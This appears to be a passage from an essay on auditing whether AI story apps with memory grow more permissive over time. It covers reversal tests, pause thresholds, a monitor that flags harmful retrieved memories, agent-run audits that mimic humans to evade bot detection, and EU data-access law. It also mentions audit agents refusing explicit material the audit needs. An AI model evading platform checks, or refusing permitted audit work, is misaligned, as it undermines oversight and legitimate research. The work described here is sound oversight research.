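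The partial reset tests the software by restoring people's original setting but keeping their old memories. If they keep getting severe stories while people with the full reset don't, the stored information is causing the persistence. An assistant may not notice when a user's taste changes back. *HorizonBench* tested 25 leading models on simulated six-month histories in which a life event had changed what the user wanted. All of them picked the outdated preference more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly across the wrong answers. The best model answered 52.8% of all questions correctly, although the benchmark included only questions that five other models got wrong without the history. For two of the newest models, adding a sentence that stated the change raised accuracy by 11 to 22 points. A reversal test should therefore include users who change their behavior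 without saying so.

### When to pause adaptation

Thresholds are more credible if the company sets them before seeing any results. The story app might agree to stop automatic loosening in any of these cases:

- The shift on the neutral menu is clearly above 2 points overall, or above 5 in a subgroup chosen in advance.
- Memory raises the share of sensitive probes the system answers by more than 5 percentage points.
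- Less than half of a shift has reversed six months after a reset.

The invented trial would trigger a pause at its first result, since even the low end of the estimate, 3.4 points, is above 2. These numbers are illustrative. How large a shift a company should tolerate depends on the moral standard it adopts, and it can't derive that standard from statistics.

Checking more often raises the chance of a false alarm. If six monthly checks were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 26%. Results from the same users overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but the thresholds should still account for repeated checks.

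A pause can leave the product running. For risks that build up over time, Kasneci and Kasneci suggest measures such as restricting what a system can do, calling in a human reviewer, and stopping the system from updating its memory. A system can also intervene before a single reply. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that examines the memories an assistant has retrieved and predicts whether they will cause a violation. It caught 97% and 98% of violations in two tests, though these figures don't measure false alarms. The monitor checked for problems such as details about the wrong person, so developers would have to retrain it to recognize a memory that makes a violent request look acceptable.

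### Consent and privacy

If either side of the argument is right, a trial comparing adaptive settings with frozen ones will protect some people less than others. The adaptive group will bear the harm if its settings loosen too far, and the frozen group will miss any protection that adaptive settings give vulnerable people. Researchers can avoid the second problem by letting the software tighten limits for everyone and randomizing only whether it can also loosen them automatically. The trial would then test the effect of automatic loosening, which matters most for a ratchet.

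Fixed limits should apply to both groups, and the trial should exclude minors and anyone who, like Alice, has set a limit for themselves. Its results would then not cover some of the people who most need protection. They also might not apply to people who decline to take part, who may be more susceptible than those who consent. If the company has already decided to launch adaptive settings, it could give them to users in random order over six months. Everyone who got looser settings would have had them anyway, and the users still waiting would serve as the comparison group.

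Participants should also learn afterward what the researchers did. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people talked with a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Depending on the group, the chatbot had summaries of earlier sessions, a summary of a questionnaire, or no personal information. After a debriefing, participants could have all their data permanently removed, including their conversations. A trial of safety settings could offer the same, along with a reset of anything the app had learned during the trial.

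Monitoring creates a sensitive record. A file showing how someone's taste in sexual or violent material changed over a year could seriously harm them if it leaked. The app can reduce this risk by storing severity scores instead of stories, deleting individual records once it has calculated the group results, and running probes only on memories that are invented or come from volunteers.

European privacy law limits some of this tracking. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) say that a platform should stop collecting data to profile users while they have chosen a feed without profiling. Those users could be a natural comparison group, but a platform probably couldn't keep profiling them for that purpose without asking. The guidelines also say that platforms shouldn't permanently store an estimated age on the basis of their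 child-protection duty alone. Monitors would then have to calculate results by age group before the estimates are deleted, and keep only the totals.

### Checks from outside

Only the company can run most of this trial, and it has an interest in the result. Outsiders can run artificial accounts, but scripted ones behave too simply to stand in for most users. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) used a language model, GPT-4o, instead of scripts to run 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days after the 2024 US election. Each account had one of 14 personas, built from census data and a survey of political types. For every post, the model chose, based on the persona, whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

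Each persona controlled 80 accounts that followed the same instructions. The researchers then changed the apparent age, gender or location of some accounts to see how X responded to that signal alone. The effects averaged over all personas were mostly close to zero. The effects on individual personas went in different directions, and about twice as many were statistically significant as would be expected by chance. Roughly half of the significant effects could be flukes, but the statistical tests rejected the hypothesis that every persona was affected alike. An audit of safety settings that reported only an average could miss such differences.

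The same design could test a story app. Researchers could set up accounts with identical tastes but different declared ages, then switch half of them to milder requests after a month and measure how quickly the app follows. However, like scripted accounts, agents can't show whether an app changes people. The model behind an agent may also refuse to seek out the explicit material the audit needs to test.

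Platforms also try to detect such accounts, so Morosini and colleagues imitated human pauses, matched internet addresses to each account's supposed location, and automated the recovery of locked accounts. An ethics board exempted the study from full review, and the agents never posted anything. The team relied on a 2018 US court decision about breaking platforms' terms of service for research, and worked with a law clinic to check that the study was legal. Researchers elsewhere would need their own legal advice.

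People can also donate their data by installing a browser extension or sharing downloaded conversations. The students in Jain and colleagues' study did something similar. Donated conversations let researchers see real requests and test how a model responds with and without the memories built from them. But researchers can't tell from these conversations how the donor would have changed without the assistant. Morosini and colleagues add that recruiting people is expensive and that researchers can't choose which kinds of user volunteer. People embarrassed by their requests are unlikely to share them, and conversations often contain other people's secrets.

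### What European law offers researchers

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to some of the data companies hold. Its strictest rules apply to "very large" platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), Article 40 of the act gives independent researchers access to data that is already public on these services. Researchers at recognized institutions can also apply for internal data if they study risks to society, such as harm to minors or to mental well-being, or whether a company's safeguards work. A national regulator decides within 80 working days but can extend the deadline. Researchers may have to use the data on a secure system that doesn't let them copy it.

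The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) set the rules for access to internal data, and applications opened in October 2025. The DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) describes one team that applied for TikTok data on the day the portal opened and was rejected almost four months later. The application failed five of seven criteria, including proof that the team was independent of commercial interests. In May, Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) reported that researchers had filed almost 50 requests and that none had yet obtained data. The day before that report, regulators met the platforms to help launch the first requests, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026).

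Regulators have also had to enforce access to public data. Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Years On* notes that X's €120 million fine under the DSA was partly for failing to provide it. Britain is still developing its own system. *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (Gardener, 2026) summarizes an independent report which found that researchers there still face significant barriers.

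It is only partly settled whether these rights cover chatbots. On August 31, 2026, the EU designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. By January 2027, OpenAI must start assessing and reducing risks that include those to minors and to users' mental well-being. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has about 159 million users in the EU. Most people use ChatGPT for conversations that may involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case that chat is a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess, but regulators haven't decided.

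If the act covers only ChatGPT's search function, researchers could study which sources it cites but might have no right to data on whether it becomes more permissive toward returning users, because memory, roleplay and the sensitive-content switch belong mainly to the chat function. The right to public data helps little here, since most conversations are private. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the group AlgorithmWatch is already using its access to internal data to study Google's AI summaries, so the process can work for AI features within search.

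Even with full coverage, smaller story and companion apps would fall below the threshold. Article 40 also gives researchers a right to data, but it doesn't oblige a company to run a trial with frozen settings. Researchers could ask for the results of experiments the company has already run, but only if they know the experiments exist. Companies are supposed to publish data catalogs to help, but the catalogs don't have to be complete.

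### What companies publish now

The act also requires very large services to publish yearly risk assessments and independent audits. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reviews this year's reports. Generative AI now appears throughout them, whereas last year most companies treated it as an emerging threat. Google added risks concerning self-harm and unhealthy relationships with chatbots. X, which is under investigation over sexual images made by Grok, acknowledged that AI makes such images cheaper to produce but mostly discussed images made elsewhere.

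Scott and Jahangir note that the documents measure companies against the risks listed in the act and don't establish whether users are safe. Some figures are also hard to interpret. TikTok reported labeling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but it was unclear what share of the platform's AI-generated videos that was.

A count of loosened settings would also be hard to interpret unless the company published how many accounts it had, how many settings were tightened, and whether users or software made the changes. The company could add results from a fixed set of test prompts, run with and without memory, without revealing anything about individual users. OpenAI's first risk assessment for ChatGPT under the act would be an obvious place to start publishing this data.
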